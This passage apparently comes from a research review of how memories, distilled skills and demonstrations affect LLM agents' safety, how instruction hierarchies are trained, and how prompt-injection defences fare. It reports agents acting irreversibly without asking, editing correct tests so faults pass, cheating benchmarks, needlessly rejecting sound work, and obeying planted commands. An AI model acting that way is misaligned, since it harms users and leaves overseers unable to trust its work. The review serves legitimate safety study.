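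In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B that built its own demonstrations behaved steadily until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and it seems to have concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A single badly chosen success can apparently be enough to make an agent worse, though this was one simulation with ten test questions.

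Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a 40-case test of the same kind on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses with or without the history. With the history, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 40% to 100% in sales, but stayed at 0% in finance. Ten of the models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of the sales cases even without a history, so the sales results are weaker evidence about the effect of memory than the others.

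In these cases, models treated past approval as a reason to repeat an action even when the new situation made it harmful, much as Vaid's agents copied a cheat marked as accepted. An agent whose quick answers from unchecked tool outputs had earned good ratings might well keep giving them. The cases don't test this, because the reason for caution was often obvious, as when the user had been shot. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

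*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) names two ways that remembered success can mislead an agent. In success-only recall, the memories show risky behaviour turning out well, such as borrowing heavily to invest and making a profit, but include no losses, and the model then gives overoptimistic advice. In task-completion bias, the memories show workflows that got the job done, and the agent follows them even if that means sharing a password. Both seem to result from filtering memories for success, but Xie and colleagues identified them by reading what the models wrote and did not compare memories of successes with memories that included failures. They also planted the misleading entries, as an attacker might.

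In 83 of the benchmark's tasks, a tool returns something the agent should handle carefully, such as private details nobody asked for or a misleading instruction, and some of the stored workflows handled such outputs badly. Nine models behaved unsafely in 64% to 85% of these tasks in the first of three rounds. However, removing the memory made almost no difference to the two models tested without it. Qwen3-32B behaved unsafely in 77.1% of tasks with the memory and 78.3% without it, and Qwen3-Next-80B did so in 78.3% with it and 77.1% without it. These models evidently mishandle such outputs even without the memory, so these high rates are poor evidence that remembering successes makes them do it.

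Memory mattered much more in the other part of the benchmark, which consists of 108 requests for advice. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27.3% of the time without memory and 67.0% with it. A safety instruction lowered the rate to 46%, and letting the model search the web and correct its own memories lowered it to 19%.

### Skills distilled from harmless work

An agent can turn its past runs into skills instead of storing them whole. Skills are reusable instructions for planning a task, using tools and recovering from errors. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) distilled skills from successful runs on harmless tasks and gave them to agents built on five models. On three benchmarks, which covered online services, computer use and simulated household jobs, the skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by an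 average of 10.3 percentage points. When users made harmful requests, the share of runs with an unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points, with increases for every model on every benchmark. In one example, an agent that had refused to microwave a mobile phone without skills recognised the danger when given them but still turned the microwave on.

More text in the context doesn't explain the result. The average rate of unsafe actions was 53.4% with skills that matched the request, 43.4% with random skills from the same collection and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. Skills made the agents more willing to start harmful tasks as well as better at finishing them. In 24 of 50 runs that became unsafe when the agent received skills, it never achieved the harmful goal.

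Skills that experts wrote from scratch, with no selection from past runs, raised unsafe actions by 12.7 points, slightly more than the distilled ones, so selecting for success isn't the whole explanation either. Clear instructions for getting things done may make an agent act where it would otherwise have stopped. Zhang and colleagues also had the skills revised over 100 rounds, keeping revisions that did well on harmless tasks. Accuracy rose by another 9.6 points and unsafe actions by another 4.9.

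The distilled skills led to more unsafe actions than the runs they came from, which suggests that developers should be more wary of summaries than of whole demonstrations. The study is only weak evidence about trust in tools, because the harmful requests came from the user and the agents saw no false tool outputs. It does show that a procedure can omit the question of whether to act, and that agents using such a procedure stop less often.

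### From one occasion to a standing rule

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied what happens when an agent applies a sensible lesson where it doesn't belong. Let $H$ be the interaction in which an agent forms a memory $m$. The scope $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ is the set of situations in which the lesson is justified, $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ is the set that the memory covers as written, and $\operatorname{sc}_\pi(m)$ is the set in which the agent $\pi$ actually acts on it. The agent overgeneralises in writing if

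$$\operatorname{sc}(m)\setminus\operatorname{sc}(H)\neq\varnothing,$$

which means that the memory covers situations where the lesson isn't justified. It acts without justification in any situation $x$ that belongs to $\operatorname{sc}_\pi(m)$ but not to $\operatorname{sc}(H)$. If $x$ is in $\operatorname{sc}(m)$, the agent has followed a note that was too broad. If not, it has stretched the memory in reading it.

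Suppose acting without checking is right in one context and harmful everywhere else. An agent that exactly follows a note recording both the action and its context does no harm. If the note leaves out the context, the agent will act harmfully on every later task outside it. The same could happen with trust in tools. "Accept totals from the accounting system" may be a good rule, but "accept totals" would also cover totals in the supplier's email. If all the practice tasks use the accounting system, both rules work every time, so a success filter can't separate the two rules.

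Liang and colleagues count a raw transcript as having exactly the right scope, since it records only what happened. This is true more by definition than in practice, because a transcript doesn't include the limits of its lesson. The agent has to infer them, as it does with any demonstration.

#### Permission to stop asking

To create the memories, an agent carried out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the job and wrote a note. A fresh session then loaded either the note or the raw transcript and was given a simulated task with much higher stakes. In 200 of these tasks, an agent that looked around would find a reason to consult the user before doing something irreversible. The table shows how often five Claude models went ahead without asking,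 averaged over everyday and coding tasks.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

In one task, Sonnet 4.6 was asked to apply the settings for a $1.2 million payment run, which would send the money to an unfamiliar outside account. It questioned the account in all ten trials without memory, but applied the settings in all ten trials when its memory included a note from an earlier deletion task.

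Another 100 tasks test trust in tools more directly. No user was available, but the agent could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. For example, a tool showed two appointments on the same file that looked like duplicates. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 compared the underlying records and found that the appointments belonged to different people. With a note, it cancelled one straight away in all ten trials. This is factual reliance, because the agent acted on a plausible tool output that it could have checked. Across the four sets of tasks, two that called for asking the user and two that called for a check, notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to between 66% and 81%.

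The user had only told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, so its failure to check tool outputs was an unintended side effect. Even a request to "prioritize speed here" on a single chore had a similar effect. With notes from those chores, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 72% of the coding tasks, compared with 66% after the permission to stop asking. This is good evidence that memories of routine work can make an agent check less, but weaker evidence about ordinary demonstrations, in which nobody tells the agent to hurry or stop asking. Liang and colleagues also designed the tasks to provoke this failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in real use.

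Notes did more harm than transcripts in most of the models, and one reason may be that they turned single requests into standing rules. A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But broad wording can't fully explain the harm, because even relatively narrow notes led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of trials, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its permission notes, yet the notes still increased its unsafe actions in all four sets of tasks. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent will act safely on its notes just because the notes look reasonable.

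Transcripts were about as harmful as notes in one kind of task, where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions marked as already reviewed and one of them was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of these tasks with either form of memory. Liang and colleagues can't yet explain why. An agent that has seen its user approve things without much checking may be especially ready to accept someone else's approval, but this is a guess.

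#### Successful repairs that taught the wrong lesson

The most informative experiment on success filters used software tests. An agent first worked through ten small repairs in which a test failed because it was out of date. The code was correct and locked, so updating the test was the right fix. The agent then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the locked code contained a fault, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. The table shows how often the agent instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault.

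| Model | No memory | Raw transcripts | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The agent was right to override a tool output, the failing test, in the first ten tasks, where it was misleading, but it kept doing so in later tasks where the test was accurate. A run of real successes, none of which showed the test being right, had led the agent to trust that tool too little, whereas people usually fear that successful demonstrations will create too much trust. This supports the broader point that successes drawn from one kind of situation can teach an agent a bad rule about when to believe a tool.

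The form of the memory mattered a great deal, though. Raw transcripts most resemble ordinary demonstrations, and only Sonnet 4.6 did clearly worse with them than with no memory. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did slightly better. Fable 5's result means little, because a safety filter ended 91% of its transcript sessions. Given the argument from selection, we would expect ten one-sided successes to do more harm. Most of these models apparently did not conclude from a string of similar runs that a failing test is always wrong, but once they had written that conclusion down, they followed it. Each model had only six notes, so the exact figures are less certain than they look.

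The notes also increased cheating on a benchmark whose tests contradict its instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by four percentage points and Fable 5's by one.

#### Rigour that rejects sound work

Memories can also make an agent too doubtful. In another experiment, users described setbacks that they blamed on overly kind feedback, such as failing an exam after teachers overlooked vague reasoning. The models wrote notes about this and later reviewed 40 sound arguments in fresh sessions. Without the notes, they claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of the arguments. With the notes, the rate rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. All five Claude models also marked down strong mathematical proofs.

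Requests for kindness had the opposite effect. After a user asked for comfort, Opus 4.7 missed errors in 21.8% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 15.6%.

These experiments measured how models judged a user's work, not tool outputs, but they suggest a risk in trying to make agents careful by giving them memories that favour care. The notes seem to have made the models more critical in general rather than better at finding real flaws. For example, notes about rigour led Fable 5 to reject over half of the sound arguments, although notes about permission and test repairs hardly affected it.

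### When memory contradicts what the agent sees

An agent can also rely on stored text when newer information contradicts it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied office assistants whose memories fill up with ordinary correspondence. In one case, the assistant was asked to confirm an address in an email thread that gave a corrected postcode, but it replied with the old postcode from its memory. In another, it quoted internal figures to an outside creditor.

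Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested the same requests against memory snapshots of different sizes, to separate the effect of memory from changes in the incoming mail. They counted replies that were unsafe with memory but safe without it, and whose unsafe content came from a stored record. The rate tended to rise as the memory grew. This measure leaves out replies that memory made safer, so the upward trend is more informative than the level. Most of the failures were leaks or unauthorized promises, which have little to do with trust in tools. The postcode case is more relevant to that trust, because the agent believed one retrieved text over a newer one that contradicted it.

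Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, made the contradiction deliberate. They gave web-browsing agents short pieces of advice in the form of memories, some helpful and some plausible but wrong for the task. On 77 tasks, five models followed the wrong advice at the first step 63% to 72% of the time. To measure the cost, Chen and colleagues took the set $\mathcal{C}$ of tasks in which the agent had complied and compared its success without the memory, $y_i^0$, and with it, $y_i^c$:

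$$\text{DPC}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\left(y_i^0-y_i^c\right).$$

The damage per compliance ranged from 2.1 percentage points for the weakest model to 25.5 for Qwen3.5-27B. Stronger models weren't much more likely to comply, but they started with higher success rates, so compliance could lower them more. The researchers chose these 77 tasks because memory affected them, which probably exaggerates the damage. However, the pattern held on 231 new tasks they built without selecting by outcome.

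In one group of the new tasks, the web page displayed a correction and the agent's memory contained an explicit instruction to ignore it. Without the memory, four models solved between 3.6% and 25.0% of these tasks. With it, three of them solved none and the fourth solved 1.8%. The page is the output of the agent's browsing tool, so text elsewhere in the context can evidently make an agent disregard a correct tool output. A demonstration would have to convey this distrust by example rather than by instruction, which may well be harder.

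The memory's position hardly mattered. When Chen and colleagues placed the same wrong advice either in the system prompt or at the foot of each page the agent read, the damage differed by at most half a point in each of three models. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was 21.2 points in the system prompt and 20.8 at the foot of the page. This fits Bronder's finding that a model adopted a false code about as often from plain text as from a tool result. Chen and colleagues conclude that a tool output would have the same effect. That seems likely, although they tested text at the foot of a page rather than a separate result from a memory tool. If they are right, developers can't make a bad demonstration safe by moving it to a less authoritative place.

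Adding a warning to verify before acting reduced the damage that wrong advice did to Qwen3.5-27B by 17.2 points, but it also cut the 30.7-point gain from helpful advice by 11.0 points. Chen and colleagues had more success with an agent that tried each task without memory and consulted it only after failing. With helpful advice, this agent solved 50.6% of the 77 original tasks, compared with 41.6% for an agent that saw the advice from the start. They did not test the method with wrong advice. It also depends on the agent finding out that it has failed, so an agent that reported the supplier's total as £3,800 without learning of the error would not try again.

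## Training models to rank instructions, and what demonstrations do to the ranking

Wrong advice in an agent's memory did about as much damage when it was placed in the system prompt as when it was placed at the end of a web page. This is surprising, because AI companies train their models to give system prompts far more authority than tool outputs. The models learn an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources that determines which instructions they follow when instructions conflict. The ranking has made models much better at ignoring planted commands, but demonstrations are hard to place in it, because a demonstration can be in a trusted message while containing a copy of an untrusted email and a reply that acts on it.

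### The ranking and how models learn it

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They ranked system messages first, user messages second and tool messages last, and trained GPT-3.5 to follow that order. OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user.

The training used both harmless and conflicting examples. A harmless example split an ordinary request across levels. For instance, the system message might ask for answers in Spanish and the user for a short poem, and the model learned to write a short poem in Spanish. In a conflicting example, a lower-level message contradicted a higher-level one, and the model learned to answer as if the lower-level message weren't there. Without the harmless examples, a model could do well in training by ignoring everything below the top level.

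Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the ranking as a set of acceptable responses that each level can narrow. Let $F_0$ be all possible responses, $G_i$ the responses that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, counting down from the system message, and $F_i$ the responses still acceptable after that level. Then

$$F_i = F_{i-1}\cap G_i,\quad\text{or}\quad F_i = F_{i-1}\ \text{ if that would leave nothing.}$$

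The model follows a lower instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher one, and otherwise ignores it.

Read literally, this rule would not protect the user with the supplier's email. The user asks for a summary, and the email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox. An agent can do both, so the instructions don't conflict, and under the rule the agent would obey the email. Guo and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they call tool messages untrusted and test whether models ignore planted commands. But ranking tool messages last still gives them some authority, and an agent that reads strangers' emails needs a rule that gives them none.

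Anthropic's and OpenAI's published guidance does take the stronger position. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, that instructions in tool results and documents should be "treated as information rather than as commands that must be heeded". Claude may still consider that an email contains instructions when it decides how to carry out the user's request. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, also told models to treat instructions in tool outputs as information, and applied the same rule to quoted text in any message. By 2025, the Spec said tool messages had no authority.

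OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. One addition bears on demonstrations. It is a new subsection that, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

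### Training against conflicts without teaching refusal

Guo and colleagues wanted training tasks that a model could fail only by mishandling a conflict between instructions. They used easy tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, and graded each response with a short program because models can learn to exploit an AI judge. Another model, with its safety guardrails removed, wrote the conflicting lower-level message. It tested each message on the model in training and revised it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts, so the attacks had to improve as the model did.

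A model that refused everything would pass many of these tasks. To prevent that, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message labels as not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure. The table shows average scores, where 1 is best, for GPT-5-Mini trained with and without them.

| Training tasks | Keeps to the ranking | Avoids needless refusal | Helpfulness on safety tests |
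|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.773 |
| Without harmless look-alikes | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.613 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the worse model. A developer could make the same mistake with demonstrations by picking whichever set gives the lowest attack success rate.

Training with all the tasks raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed internal set of planted commands for agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2. The model became slightly less pleasant to use, and its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

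Fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, so Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked its responses. An attacking model trained against the finished defence also improved gradually. The training therefore makes attacks harder and more expensive but doesn't rule them out.

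Reminders in the prompt became less useful after training. Repeating the higher-priority instruction after the lower-priority one made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust. In the trained model, such reminders added little robustness and caused a larger loss of capability, and some made both worse. Demonstrations of wariness are also added to the prompt, so one that helps a weakly trained model may do little for a well-trained one.

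Training can also target some conflicts more strongly than others. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Llama model on five levels, from platform policy (level 0) down to tool outputs (level 4). Each conflict came with a response that followed the higher level and one that followed the lower. The loss for such a pair is

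$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta r-\delta(i,j)\big),\qquad \delta(i,j)=\alpha\,(j-i)(k-1-i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $\Delta r$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the correct response. The margin $\delta$ sets how large that shift should be when level $j$ tries to override level $i$, out of $k$ levels. Compared with ordinary preference training, this improved adherence to the ranking and halved needless refusals.

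With Bolliger and Jäger's settings ($\alpha=0.3$, $k=5$), the margin is 4.8 when a tool output tries to override platform policy and 0.3 when it tries to override the user. An indirect prompt injection usually tries to override the user, which is the conflict with the smallest margin of the ten. Breaking platform policy may well be worse on average, but an agent that forwards a mailbox does serious harm even if it breaks no policy in its context.

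### How well models keep to the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between a user's request and the system message, and on conflicts between an instruction planted in a tool output and the user's task. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
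| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The companies have since released newer models, but the spread of scores still matters more than the average for a developer choosing a model. Grok resisted conflicting instructions from users but often followed those in tool outputs, so a good score on one kind of conflict doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

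Models resisted some planted instructions better than others. They kept to restrictions on disclosing information in 80.3% of cases, but when a planted instruction asked them to change the format of the answer, such as its language, they kept to the expected format in only 49.8%. They resisted instructions to misreport the tool's output 45.4% of the time. Models may have had more training against leaks and unauthorised actions than against small changes to an answer. If so, attack tests that count only dramatic actions will overstate how reliably a model separates data from instructions.

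A detailed warning in the system prompt about planted commands raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok's resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen's stayed at about 5%. Models passed 98.3% of the tool tasks that contained no conflict, so over-refusal was not a general problem. However, a model could often pass a conflict test without finishing the user's task, so the main scores don't measure how much useful work the cautious models did.

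Agents may have to rank more sources than the usual three or four. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a privilege level next to each instruction and used up to 12 levels in a task. A model passed only if it satisfied every winning instruction and, on coding tasks, produced working code. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. The all-or-nothing scoring explains some of this drop, but even when the number of winning instructions stayed the same, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points as levels and conflicts increased. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%.

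Without specialised training, the ranking can be very weak. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), open Llama and Qwen models followed the system instruction in 4% to 18% of cases when a user instruction conflicted with it. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised this to 32% at best. In another test, both instructions were in the user's message, but one was attributed to a more authoritative source, such as a chief executive rather than an intern. The models followed that instruction in 31% to 61% of cases. The comparison is rough because the tests place the instructions differently, but a claim of authority in the text seems to have influenced the models more than the system label did.

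### Who the model takes to be speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this happens because a model infers the source of a text largely from how it is written, even when a label identifies a different source.

To test this, they needed to measure the model's internal sense of who is speaking. Simply comparing user messages with tool outputs wouldn't work, because the two differ in style as well as in their labels. Ye and colleagues instead took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passage in the labels for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its reply. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. For each token $t$ with internal activity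 $h_t$, it gives

$$\text{Userness}(t)=P(\text{user}\mid h_t),$$

and similar scores for the other roles.

When Ye and colleagues applied the probes to real conversations, style affected the scores more than the labels did. In one open model, text written as private reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with its correct label, 83% with no label and 85% when labelled as a user's message. Across four models, user-style text in a tool output still scored 76% to 88% for the user role and at most 20% for the tool role.

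The scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the planted command succeeded 2% of the time when its Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. In separate attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning, rewriting the text in a different style while keeping its argument cut success from 61% to 10%. These results are good evidence that style affects both which source the model attributes text to and whether it follows commands in that text.

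The label may not disappear inside the model, however. The five scores must add up to 100%, so a strong user style can lower the tool score even if the model still registers the label. Ordinary planted commands also succeeded at most 2% of the time in all but one of the models tested. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models recognising familiar attacks rather than reliably identifying where text comes from. If that is right, the resistance may not extend to a polite, businesslike request in a supplier's email.

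### Where a demonstration stands

Suppose a developer adds a successful past run to the system prompt. In the run, a supplier's email asks for confirmation of a delivery address, and the agent provides it. The demonstration now contains the developer's introduction, an earlier user's request, the supplier's words and the agent's reply, all inside the most trusted message. There are several ways to decide what authority it has:

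- **By its container.** Everything in the system prompt has system authority. This would promote the supplier to the top of the ranking, which no developer would want.
- **By its status as quoted text.** The email counts as data wherever it appears, as in the first Model Spec. This stops the copied request from acting as a command, but it doesn't deal with the agent's reply, which influences the model by example without commanding anything.
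- **As evidence of what the developer wants.** The model may infer that the developer approves of doing what suppliers ask. This is a reasonable inference if the developer wrote the example for that purpose. If the developer kept the run only because it succeeded, a success filter has created the appearance of delegated authority that nobody meant to give.

The last reading seems most important for agents. Models should use such evidence under OpenAI's new guidance on context, and a sensible assistant would do so. A developer can reduce the ambiguity by saying what the model should learn from an example.

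If the developer instead writes the run as earlier turns of the conversation, its formal rank changes. IHEval, a 2025 benchmark described by Zeng and colleagues, ranks conversation history below the user's message and above tool outputs. The privilege labels that Zhang and colleagues propose could mark the copied email as less trusted than the text around it, since one message can contain several privilege levels. But current models are sensitive to how such labels are written. Switching notations lowered GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the coding tasks by about eight points.

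The findings on role confusion suggest that where a demonstration is placed may matter less than how it is written. The model could still treat the supplier's request as a user's request, and the agent's reply as something it would write itself. Ye and colleagues also found that text registers less as system text the deeper it sits in a long system prompt, and that adding more system labels doesn't help. A demonstration that comes after many others may therefore carry little of the system prompt's authority, though it could still work as an example.

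### Whether training or demonstrations win

Let $P$ be the probability that an agent obeys a planted command. A simple model of the competing influences is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=b-h+d,$$

where $b$ is the starting tendency to obey, $h$ is the reduction from hierarchy training and $d$ is the increase from demonstrations in which an agent obeys tool text. If training dominates, $d$ is close to zero in a trained model. If demonstrations dominate, $h$ shrinks to almost nothing once they are in the context. If the two add, both keep their size, and enough demonstrations can cancel the training.

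Reporting results in percentages can make a trained model look less responsive to demonstrations when training has only lowered the rate at which it obeys planted commands without them. Suppose an untrained model obeys 30% of planted commands, a trained one obeys 2%, and demonstrations raise the log-odds of obeying by 2 in both. The untrained model rises 46 percentage points to 76%, while the trained one rises 11 points to 13%, although the effect on the odds is the same.

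The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of compliance, and it suggests that the effects of training and demonstrations add together by default. In many-shot jailbreaking, examples still influenced models after standard safety training, and stopped doing so only when Ackerman and Panickssery trained on conversations that contained bad examples. Training can therefore override demonstrations if it covers the pattern in question. Vaid's agents copied cheats from a tool output, so an example in the lowest-ranked position can override a higher-ranked instruction, at least when the agent also has something to gain.

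Hierarchy training of the kind in *IH-Challenge* doesn't obviously cover demonstrations. Guo and colleagues put conflicting text only in lower-level messages, so that the higher-level message could define the right answer. The model therefore learned to resist a bad message below a good one, but the results don't show whether it would resist a bad example inside a trusted message.

A direct test would compare the same model before and after hierarchy training, which is feasible because the *IH-Challenge* tasks are public. Experimenters would test each version with no demonstrations, with demonstrations in which an agent follows harmless requests in tool outputs, and with equally long demonstrations in which it treats such requests as data. They would then plant commands in tool outputs and compare how much the demonstrations change each version's log-odds of obeying them. They should also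 vary whether the demonstrations appear in the system prompt or in earlier turns, and include tasks where the user has authorised the agent to follow a tool's instructions.

### Commands have ranks, facts do not

Even a perfect instruction hierarchy would not correct the supplier's wrong total. The £3,800 figure is a claim, not an instruction, so it rules out no responses. In the notation above, $G_{\text{tool}}=F_0$, and both "you owe £3,800" and "you owe £2,800" remain acceptable. A system message requiring accurate totals would exclude the wrong answer, but the agent would still have to work out which total was wrong.

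In Choi and colleagues' test, the GPT-5.2 agent resisted nearly all planted commands but accepted about half of the forged data. This may be partly because the training that companies describe rewards a model for ignoring the wrong instructions, and a forged record may contain no instructions.

Anthropic's guidance deals with factual reliance separately. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and be more sceptical of unreliable websites. This standard is sensible, but it only works if the agent acts on the evidence it finds. When Yang and colleagues' Qwen models calculated the correct number but reported the code executor's false one, they failed to act on evidence that the tool was wrong.

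## Trials of demonstrations that show an agent being wary

Training a model to rank instructions requires access to its parameters, but any developer can change the examples in a prompt. A defensive demonstration is an example that contains misleading or hostile content and shows an agent recognising and ignoring it. Researchers have tested such demonstrations since 2023, with results ranging from almost complete protection to none. The models in these trials are old or small, and nobody seems to have repeated them on the strongest current models, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest. The reasons the results differ are more useful because they suggest what a demonstration needs to contain.

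### Four trials

Yi and colleagues used BIPIA, a benchmark of planted commands they first released in 2023. Models summarised articles or answered questions about emails, web pages, tables and code. Before each task, the prompt included examples in which a document contained a planted command and the response ignored it. It also included a reminder not to follow commands in documents.

Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, tried to protect agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. In their main test, a pop-up window told the agent to click on it. Each demonstration paired a screenshot and a task with a response in three parts,

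$$A = (r_{\text{defence}},\; r_{\text{action}},\; a),$$

where $r_{\text{defence}}$ is a written check for risks and distractions, $r_{\text{action}}$ is the agent's plan and $a$ is its action. In the defensive demonstrations, the check listed what the agent should ignore, such as the pop-up. The prompt also included demonstrations with harmless pages, in which the check found nothing unusual, so that the agent wouldn't learn to suspect everything.

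Shi and colleagues asked Gemini to summarise an email containing a command to send the user's passport number to an attacker. Their defence combined a description of indirect prompt injection with examples of the model obeying the planted command and examples of it resisting.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (November 2026) repeated the computer-agent defence with four examples and a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Their pop-ups looked ordinary. One was a notice that the session had expired, with a button that could lead to a sign-in page run by the attacker. They tested one agent that saw only screenshots and another that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The table shows attack success rates before and after each group added its defence.

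| Trial | Model or agent | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| | Vicuna-13B | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Yang, Ci and Shou | GPT-4o, pop-ups | 58.3% | 5.1% |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.6% | 89.0% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.2% | 14.6% |
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, screenshots only | 92.0% | 36.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B, screenshots and list | 89.3% | 90.9% |

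The attacks differed greatly in strength. BIPIA used fixed commands that GPT-4 followed less than a third of the time even without a defence. The Gemini trial used commands found by an automated search for wording that worked on the undefended model, so they succeeded almost every time.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. On BIPIA's code questions, GPT-4's attack success rate fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. This drop accounts for about a third of its overall improvement, although fewer than one in ten test prompts were about code. On emails, Vicuna-13B's rate nearly doubled, from 12.4% to 23.5%. The longer prompt may have confused a weak model, but Yi and colleagues did not test this.

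### The model and the position of the examples

The same defence worked far better on Gemini 1.5 Pro than on the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Shi and colleagues suggest that more capable models make better use of examples. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why one Qwen model benefited when it saw only screenshots but not when it also received a list of page elements. The two Qwen agents also saw pages with different layouts, so the list may not be the reason.

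The defence also did not improve steadily from one generation of Gemini to the next. On Gemini 2.0, three kinds of attack succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time without a defence and between 34% and 68% with the examples. Shi and colleagues call this protection marginal, which seems a little harsh as a description of results against attacks prepared without the defence in mind. The test also changed, from sending an email to creating a calendar event, so the decline from Gemini 1.5 Pro may not be entirely due to the model.

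The position of the examples mattered a lot on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a separate set of tests, attacks on the undefended model succeeded 98.4% of the time. The table shows the attack success rate with different additions to the prompt.

| Added text | Position | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description of prompt injection only | System prompt | 98.2% |
| One example of obeying, one of resisting | System prompt | 89.6% |
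| Four examples of obeying | System prompt | 95.8% |
| Four of each | System prompt | 91.6% |
| Description only | After the email | 63.4% |
| One example of resisting | After the email | 19.8% |

The low rate in the last row fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a single refusal placed after a harmful request could counteract many harmful examples. However, placing the examples late made the model's summaries worse. For emails without planted commands, an automatic quality score fell from 0.29 to 0.20 in one late-placement test and to 0.12 in the other, whereas examples in the system prompt left it almost unchanged. Text about attacks that comes between an email and its summary may distract the model from the email.

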